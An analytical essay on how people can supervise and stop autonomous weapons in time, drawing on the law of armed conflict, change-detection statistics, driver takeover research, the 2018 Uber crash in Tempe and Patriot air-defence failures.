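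The stages also affect proportionality. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the civilian harm from a strike until the weapon has found a target, and he sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person and wait, which slows the attack. It can weigh the harm itself, although he reports that nearly everyone agrees current AI is not good enough. Or its makers can program it to break off at the first sign of danger to civilians, which would make it much less useful in inhabited areas. All three require a weapon that can hold back after it has found a target. Sari does not think the law always requires a human stop, but on his account it is still hard to justify using a weapon near civilians if it cannot break off an attack.

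The Harpy can break off an attack in one situation. According to its manufacturer, it aborts if the radar stops transmitting before impact. This mechanism will not stop the attack if the radar keeps transmitting while a family walks past.

### Who answers for a decision based on old information

The law judges commanders by what they could know when they decided. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders necessarily base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. Appeal judges used a similar test in 2019 in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the former Bosnian Serb leader, asking whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. A court could not blame the commander in the example for a bus that nobody could have expected at 14:15.

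The "reasonably available" standard also places duties on commanders. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor found that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. The committee nevertheless advised against holding anyone criminally responsible for the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The aircrew had been given the wrong target, and senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency.

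It is less clear whether the test protects someone who chose a system that could not receive new information. Suppose two commanders both launch at 14:15 and both kill civilians at 14:55, when neither could have known the civilians were there. The first had only munitions without a link. The second also had munitions with a link that would have worked that day, but chose the other kind because it took less time to prepare. The second commander knew when choosing the weapon that it could not receive anything learned in the next hour. Judged on the information available then, the choice looks like a failure to take a feasible precaution, unless the minutes saved were important. The first commander has a better defence, but would still have to explain why the search needed to last an hour.

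Even the second commander would be difficult to convict of a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew that it would cause clearly excessive harm. Failing to take precautions is not a separate crime under the Statute. Someone who arranged to learn nothing may have broken Article 57 but lack the knowledge required for a conviction. The state would still be responsible for the breach.

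The person who made the decisive choice may also have had no part in the attack. The British manual extends the duty to take precautions from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers, if they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. A crew whose army bought only munitions without a link has almost no say in whether its attack can be stopped, and the officials who bought them years earlier did not plan or decide on any particular attack. Kimberley Trapp, a legal scholar cited by Sari, argues that states must develop the means of gathering information that their resources allow. If she is right, a state that could afford a way to keep its commanders informed but chose not to buy it might be responsible even when every individual did what was feasible on the day.

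## How to decide when to stop an operation

A commander with a working link can stop the weapon at any point in the search, so they have to decide what would justify stopping it. The decision is easy if someone sees a bus full of civilians beside the vehicles. It is harder when the survey is merely getting old or the screen goes blank.

### What can trigger a stop

| Trigger | In the example | What it can miss |
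|---|---|---|
| A time limit expires | The search reaches 15:20 | Anything that goes wrong earlier |
| An observed fact contradicts the authorisation | A lookout sees the bus | Facts that nobody is watching for |
| The system leaves its expected behaviour | The weapon flies outside its area | A weapon that works as designed in a place that has changed |
| The system loses its link | The commander's screen goes blank | Errors that occur while the link works |
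| The purpose has lapsed | The enemy unit surrenders | A surrender that nobody reports to the crew |

The weapon can detect an expired time limit or a lost link by itself, so these triggers work even if nobody is paying attention.

An observation can trigger a stop only if somebody knows it matters. An order that states the assumption "no civilians in the area" gives a lookout something to check, while "destroy the vehicles" alone does not. The observation also has to reach someone who can act on it, and the video of the child in Kabul did not.

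Checks on a system's behaviour miss errors in the authorisation itself. If the missiles at Minab flew where people had sent them, a monitor comparing their flight with the plan would have found nothing wrong.

Stopping an operation automatically is hardest when its purpose has lapsed, because the weapon's own sensors cannot detect that. Headquarters has to know which weapons are still operating under the old purpose, and someone there must be responsible for calling their crews.

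The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines failure broadly enough to include jamming, decoys, degraded communications and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Before certain weapons enter service, senior officials must verify that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, inputs and use that could contribute to such failures. This monitoring could reveal over several months that units are using a weapon meant for deserts in towns, but it would probably be too slow to detect a bus entering the target area.

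Adding triggers also adds needless stops. If each of the five triggers wrongly stops 2% of sound operations, and the errors are independent, together they wrongly stop almost 10%.

### How sure to be before stopping

Most evidence that something is wrong makes it more likely but does not prove it. Let p be the probability that the operation has become wrong, meaning that the commander would not authorise it if they knew the present facts. H is the harm of continuing when the operation is wrong, and B is the benefit lost by stopping when it is right.

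| | Cost if the operation is still right | Cost if it has become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | H |
| Stop | B | 0 |

On average, continuing costs pH and stopping costs (1 − p)B. Stopping is therefore better when pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

p > B/(B + H)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the commander should stop once p exceeds 10%. The 10% tolerance in the earlier calculations corresponds to that ratio.

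Nobody can measure a destroyed lorry and a dead family in the same units, but a planner can use the rule in reverse to see how a decision weighs harm against benefit. A commander who would let the search continue at a 30% chance of error is treating the harm as at most 2.3 times the benefit, and may not want to defend that ratio.

The rule also allows only two choices, continuing or stopping for good. Suppose the weapon can instead circle for five minutes without attacking, the loss from the delay is a tenth of B, and a check during the pause would reveal any error. The threshold for pausing is then 0.1/(0.1 + 9), or 1.1%, so a pause is worth ordering on much weaker evidence than a cancellation.

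A search harms no one until the weapon strikes, so p has to be below the threshold only while a strike is possible. If the weapon must report each vehicle and wait for an answer before striking, the commander can leave the check until a report arrives. The calculations below assume the harder case, in which the weapon may strike at any time without waiting for an answer.

### What a fresh look changes

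Suppose p has reached 10% and a drone looks at the area again. Its sensor detects 90% of changes and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. Out of 1,000 operations in this position, 100 have become wrong and 900 have not.

- The sensor sounds in 90 of the 100 and in 45 of the 900. Since 90 of those 135 alarms are correct, an alarm raises p to 67%.
- The sensor stays silent in the other 865 operations, of which 10 have become wrong. Silence therefore lowers p to 1.2%.

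After a silent look, p starts rising again. At two arrivals an hour, and still assuming that any arrival makes the operation wrong, p returns to 10% in 2.8 minutes. The commander should wait no longer than that before looking again, which means about 21 looks in an hour's search.

The sensor's missed detections have little effect here. A perfect sensor would lengthen the interval by only about 20 seconds, to 3.2 minutes. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each look, the chance of at least one in 21 looks would be 66%, even if nobody ever entered the area.

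The interval depends heavily on how the commander weighs harm against benefit. In the next table, the drone looks each time p reaches the threshold.

| Harm compared with benefit | Threshold | p after an alarm | p after silence | Time until the next look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 95% | 9.5% | 18 minutes |
| 9 times | 10% | 67% | 1.2% | 2.8 minutes |
| 99 times | 1% | 15% | 0.1% | 16 seconds |

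In the last row, about 85% of alarms are false, yet the commander should stop the operation at every one. Checking the area every 16 seconds is also almost the same as watching it continuously.

In the example, p is already 49% at 14:20, when the search is due to begin. One silent look would lower it to 9.1%, and it would stay under the 10% threshold for 18 seconds. A second silent look immediately after the first would lower it to about 1%.

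Repeated looks also help after an alarm. If the commander pauses the weapon when p is 67% and looks again, it takes two looks with no alarm to cancel the earlier alarm. The first look lowers p to 17% and the second lowers it to 2.2%.

These figures apply only if the errors in each look are independent. If a tree hides a family from the drone, a second look from the same angle will miss them too, and the commander will be confident for no good reason. Looking from another direction or asking an observer on the ground would be more useful than repeating the same pass with the same camera.

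### Letting the evidence accumulate

Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection. Observations follow one pattern until an unknown moment and a different pattern afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change without raising too many false alarms before it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods for doing this.

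The calculation above is a version of Shiryaev's method. Before each observation, p rises to account for the chance that something has changed since the last one. The observation then moves p up or down, and the method raises an alarm when p reaches a threshold. If a change is equally likely at every step, no other method has a shorter average delay for the same chance of a false alarm. Shiryaev's threshold depends on the chance of a false alarm the user will tolerate, whereas the commander's depends on B and H.

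Shiryaev's method needs to know how often changes happen, and a commander can rarely measure the arrival rate. Page's CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum") does without it. Each observation gets a score, ℓ, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the observation would be after a change than before. The procedure keeps a running total, W:

W(now) = max(0, W(before) + ℓ)

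It raises an alarm when the total score, W, reaches a threshold. Observations that suggest nothing has changed have negative scores, but W never falls below zero. Without that floor, an hour of quiet would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a real change would have to cancel it out before W could rise towards the threshold.

With the drone's sensor, a detection is 18 times as likely after a change as before it (90% against 5%), so it scores ln 18, or 2.9. A silent look scores about −2.3. The threshold then determines how many detections it takes to stop the weapon:

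| Threshold | What normally raises the alarm | Average looks until a false alarm | Average looks to detect a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One detection | 20 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Two detections in a row | 420 | 2.3 |

With one look per minute, the higher threshold reduces false alarms from one every 20 minutes to one every seven hours, and delays detection by just over a minute. That delay is well worth accepting if the weapon is still far from its target, but not if it could strike within a minute.

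Accumulating evidence helps most when each observation is weak. Xie and colleagues give an example where the average of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation at the 500th sample, which is too small a change to see in the samples. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift after another 60 samples, while a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at sample 112. Collecting 60 samples takes about two months if the sensor takes one a day, or one second if it takes 60 a second.

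The older Shewhart chart uses only the latest observation. It is the best method for detecting a change as soon as it happens, so it suits large, obvious events such as the arrival of the bus. It is worse at detecting small changes, such as a slow increase in foot traffic near the vehicles.

When false alarms are rare, the average delay in detecting a change is about ln(1/α)/D observations, where α is the false alarm rate per observation and D is the average score of an observation after the change. Reducing false alarms from one in 100 observations to one in 10,000 therefore doubles the delay. A sensor that doubles D halves the delay without causing more false alarms. *Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025) uses the same relationship for drones.

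Better sensors are usually more expensive to use. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) describes a procedure for a monitor that can choose between sensors of different quality, with a limit on how much of the time it may use each one before a change. The procedure can still detect a change nearly as fast as constant use of the best sensor would, with at most a fixed extra delay. This would suit a unit that always has a poor camera overhead but can only occasionally send a drone down for a closer look.

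### Monitoring a machine's own predictions

Change detection can also check whether a system is still in the kind of situation it was designed for. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) applies CUSUM to self-driving cars. A car's software predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and its error can be measured a moment later from their actual positions. If the errors grow, the traffic may no longer resemble the software's training data.

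Large prediction errors are normal in a busy city centre but suspicious on a motorway, so a single threshold doesn't suit both. Across three sets of driving data and two prediction programs, between 6% and 42% of errors belonged to a distinct high-error group. Guo and Su's monitor estimates which group each error belongs to and adjusts its threshold to match. In simulations where the car tended to stay in one kind of traffic for a while, its average delay was 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 for a single threshold, and false alarms were about half as frequent.

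Guo and Su also varied how much information the monitor had about what the errors would look like after the change. With full information, it detected the change in 8.2 steps, and with none it took 12.4, at nearly the same rate of false alarms. The 12.4-step figure is more relevant to weapons, because planners seldom know in advance how an operation will go wrong.

The researchers created artificial changes for these tests by taking recorded traffic and distorting the vehicles' paths from a chosen moment to make the predictions fail. This gave them an exact time from which to measure the delay, but real changes such as a flooded road or a street market might produce a different pattern of errors. The researchers left the question of what the car should do after the alarm to future work.

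*Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) extends the approach from single vehicles to groups of robots, using a form of CUSUM that works on a recent window of observations. A swarm of weapons would need something similar, since each weapon might behave normally while the group drifted towards a village.

None of these monitors can detect a change that does not appear in their data. For example, a family beside a lorry may not affect how well the weapon predicts the lorry's movements.

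### When nobody answers

A monitor may raise an alarm that nobody sees, or a supervisor may send a stop command that never arrives. The weapon then follows its default, which may be to continue unless someone tells it to stop, or to stop unless someone renews its authorisation.

Suppose the link fails at 14:30. A weapon that continues by default will search until 15:20, and the chance that someone enters the area in those 50 minutes is 81%. If the authorisation expires every three minutes, the weapon stops by 14:33, and the chance that someone enters before then is under 10%.

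Expiry causes some needless stops. If 1% of renewals fail to get through, and the weapon needs 20 of them in an hour, 18% of searches that should have continued will end early. Allowing the weapon to miss one renewal and stop only after two in a row would reduce this to about 0.2%, but it could then go up to six minutes without supervision. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a hill or a jammer that blocks one message will probably block the next. An enemy who learns that the weapon stops when renewals fail can also stop it just by jamming it.

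Losing the link may itself be evidence that something is wrong. Suppose p is 5%, and links fail in 10% of operations that have gone wrong, because of fighting nearby, but in only 1% of the others. A lost link then raises p to 34%, far above the 10% threshold.

Whether a system should stop or continue by default when the operator is silent therefore depends on how much harm each choice could do if it were wrong. Needlessly stopping a weapon that searches for lorries near a village wastes a sortie, but letting it make a needless strike may kill a family. With a ship's defence against incoming missiles, the crew might die if the system stops. If B is nine times H, the threshold rises to 90%, and it would be dangerous for the authorisation to expire whenever the operator was busy.

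Amoroso and Tamburrini use ethical and legal arguments to draw a similar division in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for ICRAC. They would let a machine attack subject only to a human veto when it defends sites or vehicles with people in them. They would require a person to approve each attack on targets that planners have already identified and mapped. In all other cases, a person would have to choose the target, unless states agree on a specific exception. They regard loitering as a strong reason for closer control, so a veto alone would probably not be enough for the hour's search in the example.

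An expiring authorisation falls between approval and a veto. The supervisor doesn't approve each strike, but has to keep confirming that the search should continue. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels don't include this arrangement, though it would let one person supervise a search in which no strike has to wait for approval.

#### What happened to the robotaxis

Stopping to ask for help can also cause harm. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

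Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called this an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software was at fault (Fortune, 2025). He said that autonomous vehicles generally stop and request help when uncertain. A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stopped taxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a company that handles each car separately.

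The same surge in requests could occur in a unit that supervises many weapons. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one person can renew the authorisations of at most six weapons every three minutes, which leaves no time for anything else. If a dust storm caused all six to send extra requests, that person could not keep up. Weapons whose authorisations expire without renewal would then stop. Stopping is usually acceptable over a battlefield, although it was a nuisance on a San Francisco street.

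Overloaded supervisors may also start renewing without checking the operation. The system could guard against this by accepting a renewal only if it refers to an observation made since the previous renewal.

#### Which default US policy chooses

By default, the Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to stop or consult an operator only if it cannot stay within its limits. A weapon that loses its link at 14:30 but can still finish by 15:20 has not breached that requirement. Scharre (2023) notes that the directive previously required measures that "ensure" such behaviour, while the current edition requires "sufficient confidence".

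US targeting doctrine may be moving towards continuing by default. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The revision envisions systems in which AI starts actions that people now start, while humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the change happens, though, an action will go ahead when a supervisor says nothing, instead of waiting for approval.

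### Why the cost rule cannot replace the law

If a commander values the benefit at 99 times the harm, then under the rule the attack continues until p exceeds 99%. At 98%, the commander would still strike what is almost certainly a school. IHL does not permit this, because the duty to cancel under Article 57(2)(b) applies whatever the benefit of the attack.

Under the proportionality rule, the only benefit that can be weighed against harm is military advantage. When estimating the benefit, B, a commander might also count the price of the munition, a superior's impatience or the political value of a quick success, so an attack can fail the legal test even if the commander judges that its benefit outweighs the harm.

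The commander therefore has to settle the legal questions before using the cost rule, which can lead to an earlier stop but can never postpone one that the law requires. For example, a strike on the enemy unit's vehicles at 14:50 may still be lawful while the unit is negotiating its surrender. If the commander thinks the unit is 40% likely to surrender within the hour, the rule can help in deciding whether to call it off anyway, since the strike would gain nothing if the unit surrendered and might wreck the talks.

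A low p does not end the legal duties. Under the rule with a 10% threshold, the operation continues when p is 5%, but if a drone overhead could check the street in ten seconds, the duty to take feasible precautions may still require the commander to look.

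## How to check that a person can act in time

A supervisor can correctly decide to stop a weapon and still be too late. To check for this, an assessor compares the time needed to stop the weapon with the time left before the strike.

Suppose that at 14:55:00 the weapon in the example finds a lorry with a family standing next to it. The weapon strikes 15 seconds after it finds a target, unless someone stops it. A supervisor has a live picture and a stop button. The times in the table are invented.

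| Stage | Seconds | Clock at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor detects the family | 2 | 14:55:02 |
| The supervisor notices the alert | 5 | 14:55:07 |
| The supervisor understands what the picture shows | 10 | 14:55:17 |
| The supervisor decides to stop the weapon | 3 | 14:55:20 |
| The command reaches the weapon | 2 | 14:55:22 |
| The weapon breaks off the attack | 1 | 14:55:23 |

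The stopping time is 23 seconds, but the weapon strikes at 14:55:15, while the supervisor is still working out what the picture shows. The command and the weapon's response take three seconds, so the supervisor needed to press the button by 14:55:12.

Even if the sensor, the radio and the weapon responded instantly, the person would still need 18 seconds, so faster electronics would not solve this. A weapon that waited 30 seconds before striking would leave seven seconds to spare. Earlier information would help even more. If a drone had shown the family arriving at 14:54:00, the supervisor would have had 75 seconds.

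The person's 18 seconds make up most of the stopping time, so the result depends on where the assessor gets that figure. The largest set of measurements comes from research on automated cars.

### How quickly drivers take over

Some automated cars let the driver look away from the road, but ask the driver to take over in situations the car cannot handle. The takeover time runs from that request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Almost all of the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car.

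The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects how long they chose to take rather than how fast they could take over. Across all the studies, the average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency.

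Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| A device in the driver's hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| An alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |
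| A second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. If the effect of sound carries over to weapons, an audible alert would be an easy way to save a second. Because practice speeds up responses, exercises may underestimate how long a supervisor would take in a real emergency. A supervisor who has already stopped three simulated strikes that morning will probably respond faster than one who faces a first emergency after months of quiet.

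An average also doesn't show how long the slowest people take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could be much longer than the averages and that collisions happen at the slow end of the range. In one experiment, older drivers who were reading when the request came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail of slow times, one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and about one in 100 would need more than 10.

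### Reaching for the wheel and understanding the road

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers define taking over in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. Others stop at the driver's first conscious input, which they usually infer from the steering wheel turning more than two degrees or the brake pedal being pressed more than 10% of the way.

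Liang and colleagues chose the second interpretation. They cite studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed across traffic situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex. If so, that time is a poor measure of how long a driver needs to understand a difficult situation.

A driver may steer deliberately and still make the wrong move. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation also matter. It cites an experiment in which non-emergency takeovers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

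For the weapon, the result depends on which response time is measured. If the supervisor needed only the drivers' average of 2.72 seconds, the stopping time would be 7.7 seconds, and the weapon would stop with seven seconds to spare. If the supervisor needs 18 seconds, it stops eight seconds too late. A manufacturer could therefore make the same weapon look controllable by measuring how fast people press a button when a light comes on.

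The longer figure, though invented, seems more realistic. A driver sees the road directly, has practised braking for years and can usually slow down without knowing exactly what is ahead. The supervisor has to work out from video who is standing next to a lorry. Pressing stop at every doubt would be quicker, but a unit that loses most of its sorties this way will probably tell its supervisors to be more certain before pressing stop.

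### How a car waits for its driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that stay in their lane on motorways without help from the driver, at speeds of up to 130 km/h. The original version took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties.

When such a car needs its driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still has not responded, the car may begin to stop by itself, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. If the car has a severe failure, it may begin to stop at once. In most cases it brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

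At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. If the handover is predictable, for instance at the car's exit, the car must issue the demand at least 524 metres before that point so that it has room to stop.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a head movement. Without them, the car must warn the driver at once and issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. A driver who fell asleep just after a check could therefore be unavailable for 55 seconds before the car began to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the car can drive safely in the meantime.

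After a demand to take over, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers can still override the system by steering, braking or accelerating while they hold the wheel.

A weapon built on the same principle would abandon the attack if its supervisor did not answer, whereas the one in the example strikes.

ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds is enough for most drivers to brake, but in the example it is only enough to notice the alert. The five seconds are meant as a minimum, but designers may well treat them as the target. The rule would also need to prohibit the weapon from firing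 if nobody answers within that time.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car was driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel, when it struck and killed a pedestrian. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
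| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

For more than four seconds, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change made it discard its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. When it determined that a crash was imminent, it delayed emergency braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. They relied on the operator to deal with the emergency, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay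 began.

By a rough estimate from the NTSB's data, the car had to start braking at least 1.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. It was then about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the braking rate that the police worked out for this car and road, it could have stopped in about 21 metres, ignoring the time the brakes need to take effect. The alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. A driver with the average response time of 2.25 seconds for urgent situations would have had to start reacting to the pedestrian about 3.5 seconds before impact.

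The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the Uber crash or make it less severe. In its summary, it identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because of her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Before the crash, Uber had stopped using a second operator in each car and seldom reviewed the videos that would have shown operators looking away. It had also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

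This operator was sitting in the vehicle, with the brake pedal in front of her and no radio link to delay her command, advantages that the supervisor of a distant weapon lacks. An assessor who measured only how quickly she could press the pedal and how quickly the brakes could stop the car would have approved the car.

### Patriot crews and other air defenders

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can carry out much of an engagement automatically. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own.

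According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. They checked the aircraft's electronic identification and received no reply. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system again misclassified an aircraft as a missile.

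A minute is more than three times the 18 seconds the supervisor needs in the example, so slow human reactions cannot explain the Tornado case. The crew had time to withhold fire, but the system reported an incoming missile and they had no information that contradicted it.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence laboratory Dstl, sets out six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed. They include having time to decide, understanding the situation, understanding the system and being able to predict its behaviour. Boardman and McNeish treat each dimension as a matter of degree. By that standard, the Patriot crew did much better on time than on understanding.

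*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems, then examines in more detail four systems that were involved in failures. These failures were the Patriot shootings and the destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Malaysian one in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020.

Bode and Watts conclude that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator has little to do most of the time, but in an emergency must judge within moments whether a complicated system is wrong. They also worry that decades of this practice have made a small human role seem normal, while diplomats still discuss what meaningful control should require.

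They would require operators to understand the situation and how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and to be able to question the system's decisions and abort an attack. They argue that better training is necessary but will not remove the problem.

Bode and Watts chose the four cases because each was a failure, so readers cannot use them to estimate how often supervision fails. The strikes on outdated information have the same limitation.

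### Why supervisors stop watching

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying the work of radar operators, asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Sitting closer to the dial or trying harder does not fully prevent this decline, because there is hardly anything to do between jumps.

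A reliable machine makes the task even duller. Suppose a supervisor reviews 20 targets a day and the system is wrong about one in 1,000. The supervisor will encounter a mistake once every 50 days on average, and on all the other days could agree without looking and be right. Even a conscientious person can come to trust the system too much this way. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and considers long periods of looking away a typical effect.

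Even someone watching the screen can trust the machine too much. In automation bias, a person gives the machine's conclusion too much weight relative to other evidence. ARI argues that under realistic conditions, this bias, short decision times and the speed of machines together turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

The two problems need different remedies. A camera that tracks the supervisor's eyes can detect that they have looked away, but not that they have stopped questioning what they see. Occasional simulated errors may help with both, since they make disagreement a normal part of the job. But a supervisor may mistake a real error for another drill, so drills have to require the same response as real errors, including pressing the button.

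### How many systems one person can supervise

A supervisor with several systems may be attentive and still be looking at the wrong one. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich described a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to attend to it before leaving it alone again. The number of robots, which they call fan-out, is:

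fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each weapon can search for 150 seconds between checks, and each check takes 30 seconds. The fan-out is 150/30 + 1, or six, because the supervisor has time to check the other five weapons while one searches. This matches the earlier limit, that one person can renew the authorisations of at most six weapons every three minutes.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it leaves no time for rest or for switching between tasks. If the supervisor needs another ten seconds to recall what is near each weapon, the interaction time rises to 40 seconds and the fan-out falls to 4.75, so one person can handle at most four weapons.

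Fan-out also describes routine work better than emergencies. Suppose that the six weapons need no routine checks, but each raises an alert at random about once every ten minutes, and each alert takes the supervisor 18 seconds to handle. About 15% of alerts will then arrive while the supervisor is handling another one. These alerts wait nine seconds on average, which lengthens the stopping time from 23 seconds to 32. So a supervisor who is busy less than a fifth of the time can still be too late for a substantial share of emergencies.

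Once a weapon has found a target, its neglect time is also much shorter than 150 seconds. With a strike due in 15 seconds, the supervisor in the example cannot handle even one weapon. A unit should therefore calculate the fan-out separately for searching and for attacking, and use the lower result unless the weapons can wait for the supervisor's answer before they strike.

### When waiting for a person costs lives

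Waiting for a person to decide can also be deadly. A missile flying at one kilometre per second that appears 25 km from a ship will arrive in 25 seconds. If a crew member needed 23 seconds to approve an interception, the same time the supervisor needs to stop a strike, the interceptor would have two seconds to reach the missile. Requiring approval for each shot would effectively leave the ship undefended.

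People could exercise their judgement earlier, when they set the system's limits and switch it on. Boardman and McNeish accept that this may be the only feasible option when a threat is too fast or there are too many systems to supervise. They add that whoever sets the limits must then anticipate the moral, ethical and legal problems that could arise.

The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world. The Tornado inquiry thought they should have been much tighter, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have. Officers could have narrowed the criteria before the war, without a one-minute deadline. Nobody did, so the crew had to rely on a classification that was too broad.

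Bode and Watts are less willing to rely on earlier decisions. They regard control at the moment of use as decisive, and would write their three conditions for it into international law. Their view is hard to reconcile with the ship example, where requiring an informed decision about each missile could get the crew killed. Advance judgement seems good enough there if almost everything that matches the criteria is a missile. Speed does not justify relying on advance judgement in the search for lorries, where waiting 30 seconds for an answer risks only missing a target.

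### A test for an assessor

An assessor should time the whole sequence in one go, from the event to the moment the system has stopped. Timing each stage separately would miss delays between stages, such as when an alert goes unanswered because the supervisor is dealing with another weapon.

1. Before the test, the assessor writes down which event should stop the system and how soon afterwards the harm would occur. In the example, the limit is 15 seconds.
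2. The people who will do the job work a normal shift with the usual number of systems and a realistic radio delay. The event comes without warning, after a long quiet period. Only each person's first event counts, because people respond faster the second time.
3. The assessor mixes in similar events where stopping would be a mistake, so that a person who presses the button at every alert does not pass.
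4. After each event, the person explains what they saw and why they acted. A trial counts as a success only if the system stopped within the limit and the explanation matches the recording.

The assessor also has to set the required success rate before the test. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of supervisors would succeed, the assessor has to test 59 people with no failures, or 93 people if the plan allows one failure. For a success rate of at least 99%, the assessor has to test 299 people with no failures to have the same confidence.

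Few units have that many supervisors, so an assessor may have to pool results from several units that use the same equipment and procedures. A smaller test can still expose a bad design. If seven of the first ten people act too late, the assessor doesn't need to test the other 49.

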